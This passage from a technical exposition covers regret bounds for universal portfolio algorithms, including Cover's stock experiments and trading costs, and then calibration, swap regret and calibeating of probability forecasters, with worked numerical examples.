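With ten assets, the factor 2^d is 1,024, whereas the conjectured factor was 10. In the proof, the market's returns lead the investor in turn to nearly all of the 2^d − 2 portfolios that divide wealth equally among some but not all of the assets. Each time she reaches one, only the assets she holds almost none of pay off, which adds an amount of order ln n to her regret. The result requires n to exceed a power of 2^d, and it leaves open how the rule performs on shorter or less hostile sequences.

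Jézéquel and colleagues repaired the rule by adding a second penalty, based on the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Cover's average depends both on how well the best portfolio does and on how many others do well, but the log barrier doesn't account for the number of good portfolios. Where the loss curves sharply, few neighbouring portfolios do nearly as well, so the new term penalizes those points more. They derived the term by approximating Cover's distribution of wealth with a truncated bell curve. Their method, VB-FTRL, has regret of order d ln(n + d), which matches Cover's algorithm up to a constant factor, and they say that a personal computer can run it with thousands of assets and periods.

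VB-FTRL still has to process the whole record every day. No method in the table achieves VB-FTRL's regret with a running time per round that doesn't grow with n.

### When the benchmark changes

A single set of fractions may be a poor benchmark over decades, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow any sequence of portfolios u₁, …, uₙ as the benchmark. The sequence's total movement P is the sum of all absolute changes in its fractions, so shifting 10% of wealth from one asset to another adds 0.2 to P.

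With d assets over n days, any algorithm provably has regret of at least order √(dnP) for some market and some benchmark with movement at most P, as long as √(dnP) is below n. For ten assets, 10,000 days and P = 1, that is 316 nats before constants. The result was unwelcome because curved losses usually allow a better rate. For squared loss on a bounded range, regret can grow like n^(1/3)P^(2/3), which is about 22 for the same n and P. Log loss is also curved, and against a fixed benchmark its curvature reduces regret from order √n to order ln n.

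The hard benchmarks keep nearly all their wealth in one asset. In each block of the game, they give every other asset either a tiny fraction or nothing. Suppose a block lasts 100 days and the tiny fraction is 1%. An investor who keeps 1% in an asset that never pays loses about 1 nat over the block. If she keeps nothing in it and it becomes the only asset that pays, she is ruined. In every block she has to learn again which assets are worth holding, at a loss of order d, although the benchmark's portfolio has hardly changed. A change from 50% to 51% adds as much to P as a change from 0 to 1%, but an investor who ignores it for 100 days loses only about 0.02 nats in a two-asset bet.

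Zhang and colleagues' Universal Dynamic Portfolio matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It runs Cover's algorithm with a fixed-share update, which on day t redistributes a fraction 1/t of the wealth evenly over all portfolios. The investor doesn't need to know n or P. If the benchmark changes only S times, her regret is of order d(S + 1) ln(dn), however large the changes are.

They also replace P with total movement measured in Jensen–Shannon distance, which fits log loss better. The distance between two portfolios is the square root of their average KL divergence from the midpoint between them. It is 0.059 for a move from 0% to 1% and 0.007 for a move from 50% to 51%. With this measure, the faster rate holds for every benchmark, but with a larger dependence on d. With the ordinary P, it holds for benchmarks that stay well away from zero in every asset, or if G is bounded.

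### Cover's test on the New York Stock Exchange

Cover tried his algorithm on pairs of stocks over 22 years ending in 1985. Stanford University puts the record at about 6,000 trading days. One dollar grew to these amounts:

| Pair | First stock | Second stock | Best rebalanced portfolio | Cover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark | $8.92 | $4.13 | $73.62 | $38.67 |
| Commercial Metals and Mei Corp | $52.02 | $22.92 | $102.95 | $72.63 |

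The best portfolio for the first pair kept 55% in Iroquois. Combining Kin Ark with Commercial Metals also helped, although Kin Ark did far worse than Commercial Metals over the whole period. The algorithm turned a dollar into $78.47 with this pair, more than either stock would have earned alone. For IBM and Coca-Cola, which moved almost in step, it barely beat the two stocks.

Cover also let the algorithm buy Commercial Metals and Kin Ark partly with borrowed money. An investor who put everything into Kin Ark with such borrowing would have lost almost all of it. But the algorithm ended with $98.42, and the best rebalanced portfolio with $262.40, because a little borrowing increased the fluctuations that make rebalancing profitable.

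For the pairs, Cover averaged over only 21 portfolios, with weights in steps of 5%. The bound for a finite list therefore guaranteed a regret of at most ln 21, or 3.04 nats, against the best of them. The regret on Iroquois and Kin Ark was 0.64 nats. This bound explains why the algorithm stayed fairly close to its benchmark, but the benchmark was high because of the stocks. Cover had picked this pair for its volatility, so the test is weak evidence about what an investor choosing stocks in 1963 could have expected.

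### Trading costs, market impact and falling markets

Cover's figures ignore trading costs, although a rebalancing investor trades every day. On the first pair, the algorithm's lead over holding Iroquois was 1.47 nats. Costs averaging 0.025% of wealth a day over 6,000 days would have cancelled that lead. Costs would have reached that level if the investor moved 1% of her wealth on a typical day and paid 2.5% on each dollar moved.

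When stocks are less volatile, much smaller trading costs can cancel the gain from rebalancing. Suppose a stock alternately rises by 1% and falls back to its old price. Rebalancing daily to half cash and half stock earns about 0.3% over 250 trading days. The investor trades about 0.25% of her wealth each day, so a 0.5% fee on each trade uses up the gain. Cover suggests trading only when the expected improvement in growth exceeds the cost.

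Part of the guarantee still holds if trading costs are proportional to the amount traded. If each of the 21 managers pays his own costs, the investor ends with at least 1/21 of what the best of them has left. She may do better, because one manager's purchases can cancel another's sales. But rebalancing costs also reduce the benchmark's wealth, and may eliminate its advantage over holding a single stock.

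The model described by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also lets the investor trade any amount she can afford at the market price. In practice, a large investor's orders move prices, usually against her. The regret bound still holds for the growth factors that actually occur, provided they apply to her whole holding. But the bound compares her with portfolios that would have made different trades, which might have led to different prices.

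Even without costs or market impact, low regret doesn't guarantee a profit. If two stocks both lose 1% every day, every constant rebalanced portfolio of them also loses 1% a day. The investor's regret is zero, and after 100 days she has 37 cents left of each dollar. Adding cash as a third asset stops the benchmark from losing money, but it raises the bound on her regret over 6,000 days by about 4.5 nats.

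With more assets, the worst-case guarantee is too weak to protect an investor's savings. For ten assets over 6,000 days, the most exact form of Cover and Ordentlich's bound is 36.5 nats, so the wealth it guarantees her is less than a quadrillionth of the benchmark's. By comparison, Commercial Metals, the best stock in Cover's examples, gained 3.95 nats in 22 years.

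## Guaranteeing calibration on any sequence of outcomes

Regret bounds limit a forecaster's total loss, but low regret does not ensure calibration. Someone who plans around a 70% chance of rain needs it to rain on about 70% of the days with that forecast. The overconfident forecaster, who announced 0.9 on 50 days and 0.2 on another 50, had a regret of −5.57 nats against the best constant forecast, yet her calibration error was 7.68 nats.

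Conversely, good calibration does guarantee low regret against constant forecasts. If a forecaster's calibration error is zero, she could not have lowered her loss by replacing each distinct probability she announced with a fixed alternative. This includes replacing them all with the same number, so no constant forecast would have done better. By the same argument, a forecaster with a calibration error of C nats has a regret of at most C nats against the constants. Her loss may still be much higher than that of an expert who uses yesterday's weather to forecast.

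### Swap regret

Swap regret is the loss that a forecaster could have saved by consistently replacing each announced probability with another. A replacement rule s turns each announcement q into s(q), as in "whenever she said 0.9, say 0.7". If qₜ is her announcement on day t, then

swap regret = max over s of Σ ( loss of qₜ − loss of s(qₜ) ).

Regret against the constants allows only rules that replace every announcement with the same number, so swap regret is at least as large.

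Under log loss, swap regret equals the calibration error. Take the m days on which she announced q, and let r be the frequency of rain on those days. Her loss on them depends on her announcement only through the KL term, so announcing s instead of q would have saved

m( KL(r, q) − KL(r, s) ).

The reduction in loss is largest at s = r, where the second term is zero. She can choose the best replacement for each announced value separately, so the largest total reduction is Σ m KL(r, q), the calibration error. In the example, the best rule changes 0.9 to 0.7, keeps 0.2 and reduces the loss by 7.68 nats.

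In *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) prove the corresponding identity for every proper loss, with that loss's divergence in place of KL. For the Brier score, swap regret is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and observed frequency. The identity is useful because learning theorists already had methods for keeping swap regret low.

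### Why a predictable forecaster fails

If a forecaster never randomises, an adversary who knows her rule can make it rain exactly when her forecast is below 0.5. Each value she announces is then followed either always by rain or never by rain, so her refinement is zero and her whole loss is calibration error. She gives the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2 every day, so over n days this error is at least n ln 2 nats.

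Low regret does not guarantee calibration. Against this adversary, the KT estimator forecasts 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.375, 0.5 and so on, while the weather alternates between dry and wet. After 100 days the estimator's regret is only 2.53 nats, but its calibration error is 71.8, because every forecast of 0.5 was followed by a dry day and every lower forecast by rain.

### Drawing the forecast at random

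In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run against an adversary who chooses the outcomes, provided she draws each forecast at random. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts, but must choose each day's outcome before seeing that day's forecast. Her expected calibration error per day then tends to zero, whatever the outcomes. Unlike the earlier regret bounds, this guarantee does not cover outcomes that respond to the announced forecast. For example, randomising may not help if a forecast of a bank run frightens depositors into causing one.

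In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) mention a particularly simple method of this kind, forecast hedging. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. Among the days she gave a 40% chance of rain, it has rained on three more days than she forecast, and among her 50% days, on six fewer. Saying 40% again would reduce the first error if the day is dry, and saying 50% would reduce the second if it rains. She therefore says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. The sum of the squares of these two errors, currently 45, then rises on average by 0.72 if it rains and by 0.59 if it doesn't. If she had simply said 50%, a dry day would have raised it by 6.25.

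She can always find either a value with no error or two neighbouring values like these. At 0% there can't be less rain than forecast, and at 100% there can't be more, so somewhere in between the errors must change sign or be zero.

Hart found a different proof in 1995, which also gives a rate. It uses the absolute calibration error, which is the absolute difference between the number of rainy days and the number forecast for each announced value, added up over all the values. The overconfident forecaster's error is 10 days, because her forecasts of 0.9 implied 45 rainy days and there were 35.

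Suppose for the moment that the adversary reveals the true chance of rain each evening. The forecaster rounds it to the nearest of K evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2K) a day to her error, or n/(2K) in total. Luck adds the rest. On m days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by at most √m/2 on average, and over all K values this comes to at most √(nK)/2. With K = n^(1/3), the two parts add up to

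n^(2/3).

Over a million days, she uses 100 values and her error is at most 10,000 days, an average gap of one percentage point.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's probabilities. But she chooses from finitely many values on finitely many days, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If she can keep her expected error at or below some level against any adversary whose random strategy she knows, then she has a single random strategy that does so against all adversaries. The theorem proves that this strategy exists but doesn't construct it.

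### How fast the absolute error must grow

The n^(2/3) bound was the best known for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson (2026) obtained the first explicit improvement, a bound of n^0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

The forecaster in Hart's proof rounds without looking at her record. Suppose she has said 30% on many days when the true chance of rain was higher, so it has rained on more than 30% of them. She can offset part of the surplus by saying 30% again on a day when the chance is 28%. Dagan and colleagues studied how much of a forecaster's error an adversary can stop her from offsetting, using a game on a row of cells. One player picks an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it after removing any minuses to its left and any pluses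 to its right. The signs left at the end represent errors she could not offset. Dai and Fishelson found a way to place the signs that leaves fewer of them.

Their argument still relies on the minimax theorem and so gives no efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, constructs an efficient forecaster whose exponent is also below 2/3, but does not specify by how much.

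No forecaster can guarantee a calibration error below order √n, even if a fair coin decides each day's weather and she knows it. If she says 50% every day, her calibration error still averages about 0.4√n by chance. Qiao and Valiant and Dagan and colleagues raised the lower bound to order n^0.54389. Ignoring constants, over a million days the old upper bound is 10,000, the new one is 9,500 and the lower bound is 1,800. The new upper bound matters mainly because it shows that the exponent can be lower than 2/3.

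Part of the difficulty comes from treating 0.495 and 0.5 as unrelated forecasts. The KT estimator's absolute calibration error over 100 days of alternating weather is 51 days, but changing its forecasts by a total of only 1.1 would make them all 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. The distance to calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that makes them calibrated. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best achievable order for this distance is √n, matching an upper bound that Qiao and Zheng found in 2024. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster doesn't need to randomise if the judge groups nearby forecasts in a suitably gradual way.

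Calibration is much harder with many possible outcomes. The number of rounds Foster and Vohra's method needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, analyse a method for which this growth is only polynomial. But the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially as the permitted average error shrinks, and they prove that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable when there are many outcomes.

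### About n^(1/3) under log loss

Calibration error in nats gives small gaps much less weight. If a forecaster says 50% and it rains on 51% of those days, each day adds 0.01 to her absolute error but only 0.0002 nats to her calibration error under log loss. Luo and colleagues prove that some forecaster keeps the expected error in nats to order

n^(1/3) (ln n)^(5/3).

Their proof also uses the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knows the chance of rain rounds it to one of about K values. Rounding now adds an error of order 1/K² a day, and random variation adds a constant for each value, up to logarithmic factors. Over n days the total is about n/K² + K, which is of order n^(1/3) when K is close to n^(1/3).

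The 1/K² estimate requires an uneven grid. Suppose the forecaster can announce 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and it never rains. She says 1% every day and loses 0.01 nats each time, which is 1/K and not 1/K². Luo and colleagues use the values

sin²( πi/(2K) ) for i = 1, …, K − 1.

For K = 10, the grid values are 2.4%, 9.5%, 20.6%, 34.5%, 50% and their mirror images above 50%. For K = 100, the lowest value is 0.025%, so a forecaster in a desert who gives that chance of rain loses only 0.00025 nats each dry day. The values are closer together near 0 and 1, where log loss penalises small errors most, and the KT prior gives equal weight to every interval between neighbouring values. The grid leaves out 0 and 1 because a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 would make the loss infinite.

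Luo and colleagues also give an explicit algorithm, but its guarantee is for a weaker measure, the pseudo-calibration error. This measure is computed from the forecaster's probabilities of announcing each value, rather than from the value she actually drew. For example, a day on which she had probability 0.2 of announcing 30% counts as a fifth of a day in the record for 30%. The bound is of order n^(1/3) (ln n)^(2/3).

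The algorithm adapts a 2007 method by Blum and Mansour. Each value on the grid has its own learner, which recommends what to announce instead. If the learner for 30% recommends 40% and the learner for 40% recommends 30%, the forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between the two values. Following the recommendations would then leave her probabilities unchanged. Each day she chooses a distribution with this property, so her expected loss equals the learners' combined loss.

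Each learner uses Laplace's rule with fractional days, then randomly rounds the result to a neighbouring grid value. Apart from rounding, it loses at most ln(n + 1) nats more than the best fixed replacement for its value. The K learners together therefore add about K ln n nats, and rounding adds about n/K².

For the Brier score, Luo and colleagues show that the same algorithm also controls the error on the forecasts actually drawn. They leave open how to construct an algorithm with this guarantee under log loss.

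Low regret against constant forecasts is far easier to achieve than low swap regret. Over a million days, the KT estimator's regret is at most 7.6 nats. The corresponding bounds for swap regret, ignoring constant factors, are about 580 nats for the explicit algorithm's weaker measure and 8,000 for the existence proof. A forecaster has to learn only one number to compete with the best constant, but to keep her swap regret low, she has to learn the right replacement for every value she forecasts. Using fewer values increases her rounding error.

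A low calibration error in nats also limits the other measures. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is at most half the KL divergence, so an error of order n^(1/3) nats implies an absolute error of at most order n^(2/3) days. But a small squared error doesn't limit the error in nats. If a forecaster says 0% on a million days and it rains once, her squared gaps add up to one millionth, but her calibration error under log loss is infinite. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, but log loss is unbounded, so the result doesn't cover it.

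### Passing the test without knowing anything

These results undermine calibration as a test of skill, because a forecaster who uses one of these methods will pass the test on any sequence, even without a barometer or a theory of the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the total score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because it also reflects how informative the forecasts are.

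Calibration is still useful to people who act on the forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* shows that it is equivalent to a guarantee for every user who has bounded payoffs and always takes the best action for the announced probability. The guarantee is that, in the long run, such a user could not have gained on average by consistently responding to some forecast differently, for example by taking an umbrella whenever the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. But this doesn't make a constant forecast of 50% informative.

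A skilled forecaster who replaces her forecasts with those of a calibration method gains calibration but discards what she knows. Foster and Hart therefore ask whether she can remove her calibration error without losing her expertise.

### Calibeating

In calibeating, a forecaster sees a rival's announcement each evening before making her own. She aims to reduce her total loss to the rival's refinement, which would beat the rival by the rival's calibration error. In hindsight she could do this by replacing each of the rival's announcements with the observed frequency, but she has to make her forecasts before she knows those frequencies.

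The solution is to run a separate KT estimator for each value the rival announces. If the rival says 0.9, she applies the KT rule to the earlier days when the rival said 0.9 and ignores the others. Foster and Hart use exactly this rule for log loss with two outcomes.

The proof takes one step for each announced value. Suppose the rival announced q on m days and it rained on a fraction r of them. By the KT bound, her loss on those days is at most mH(r) + (1/2) ln m + ln 2. Add this up over the set Q of distinct values that the rival used, and write |Q| for their number. The terms mH(r) add up to the rival's refinement. The group sizes m add up to n, and because the logarithm is concave, the sum of the ln m is largest when the groups are equal. Therefore

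her total loss ≤ rival's refinement + |Q| × ( (1/2) ln(n/|Q|) + ln 2 ).

The added loss is of order |Q| ln n.

Against the overconfident forecaster, the added loss is 4.4 nats, within the bound of 5.3. The calibeating forecaster loses 59.9 nats over the 100 days, compared with the rival's 63.2. If the same pattern continued for 1,000 days, she would finish about 70 nats ahead, because the rival's calibration error grows in proportion to time, while the added loss from learning grows only logarithmically.

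She uses the rival's numbers only as labels, so a rival who said "red day" and "blue day" would be just as useful. But the labels must recur, because if the rival never repeats a forecast, she starts a new KT estimator every day and always says 50%, and the bound guarantees nothing better.

Chen and colleagues show that the forecaster cannot avoid the added loss from learning. An adversary can play a separate game against her for each of the rival's distinct values, with independent outcomes, so that nothing she learns in one game helps her in another. Her added loss is then at least the sum of the games' minimax regrets, which is of order |Q| ln(n/|Q|). The KT estimator's worst-case regret in each game is at most 0.35 nats above the minimax regret, so her guarantee is within 0.35 nats per distinct value of the best possible.

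Chen and colleagues' reduction works with any method that has low regret against constants, so it also applies to other proper losses. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) independently extends calibeating to these losses using a different method. Whether one forecaster calibeats another can depend on the loss. *Proper Calibeating* gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score.

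### Several rivals

With N rivals, Chen and colleagues first correct each one separately as above, then combine the N corrected forecasts in a Bayesian mixture. The mixture adds at most ln N, so the forecaster's loss exceeds the lowest refinement among the rivals by at most

ln N + |Q| × ( (1/2) ln(n/|Q|) + ln 2 )

if each rival uses |Q| values. For 100 rivals who forecast in steps of 10% over 10,000 days, this is about 50 nats, of which the choice between rivals accounts for only 4.6. Foster and Hart's earlier bound grew like (N + |Q|) ln n, which is about 1,000 before constants. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ln N + |Q| ln(n/|Q|), so their method has the best possible order.

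Foster and Hart also consider a harder benchmark, which groups days by the combination of all the rivals' announcements. Suppose two rivals each say either 40% or 60%, and it rains exactly when they agree. If it rains on half of each rival's 40% days and half of its 60% days, neither rival is informative alone. Over 1,000 days, each has a refinement of 693 nats, while a forecaster who runs one KT estimator for each of the four combinations loses at most 14 nats. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rivals. With ten rivals and 11 possible values each, there are about 26 billion combinations, far too many to learn.

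### Calibeating and calibration together

A forecaster who calibeats a rival may be miscalibrated herself, and then someone else could calibeat her. Foster and Hart point out that she is calibrated exactly when she calibeats herself. To do this, she would have to announce a number equal to the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she announced that same number. Often no such number exists, but she can randomise so that the condition holds approximately on average, which gives another proof that calibration is possible. If she groups days by both the rival's announcement and her own, the same idea lets her calibeat the rival and be calibrated.

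Chen and colleagues improved the rates for the Brier score with two outcomes. Their forecaster calibeats to within a term of order |Q| ln n, and its own squared gaps add up to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They asked whether a forecaster could match the best known rates for calibeating and calibration at once.

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated while nearly preserving a rival's accuracy, for losses whose slope is bounded. If the rival uses at most about n^(1/3) distinct values, the forecaster's average gap is of order n^(−1/3) and her total Brier loss exceeds the rival's refinement by order n^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Over a million days, these are 0.01 and 100 before constants. They also proved that no forecaster can achieve a smaller order of average gap if her total Brier loss must stay within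 order n^(1/3) of the rival's on every sequence. Dagan and colleagues' result shows that a smaller gap is possible for calibration alone, so preserving the rival's accuracy requires accepting a larger gap. The theorem does not cover log loss, because the slope of log loss is unbounded near zero.
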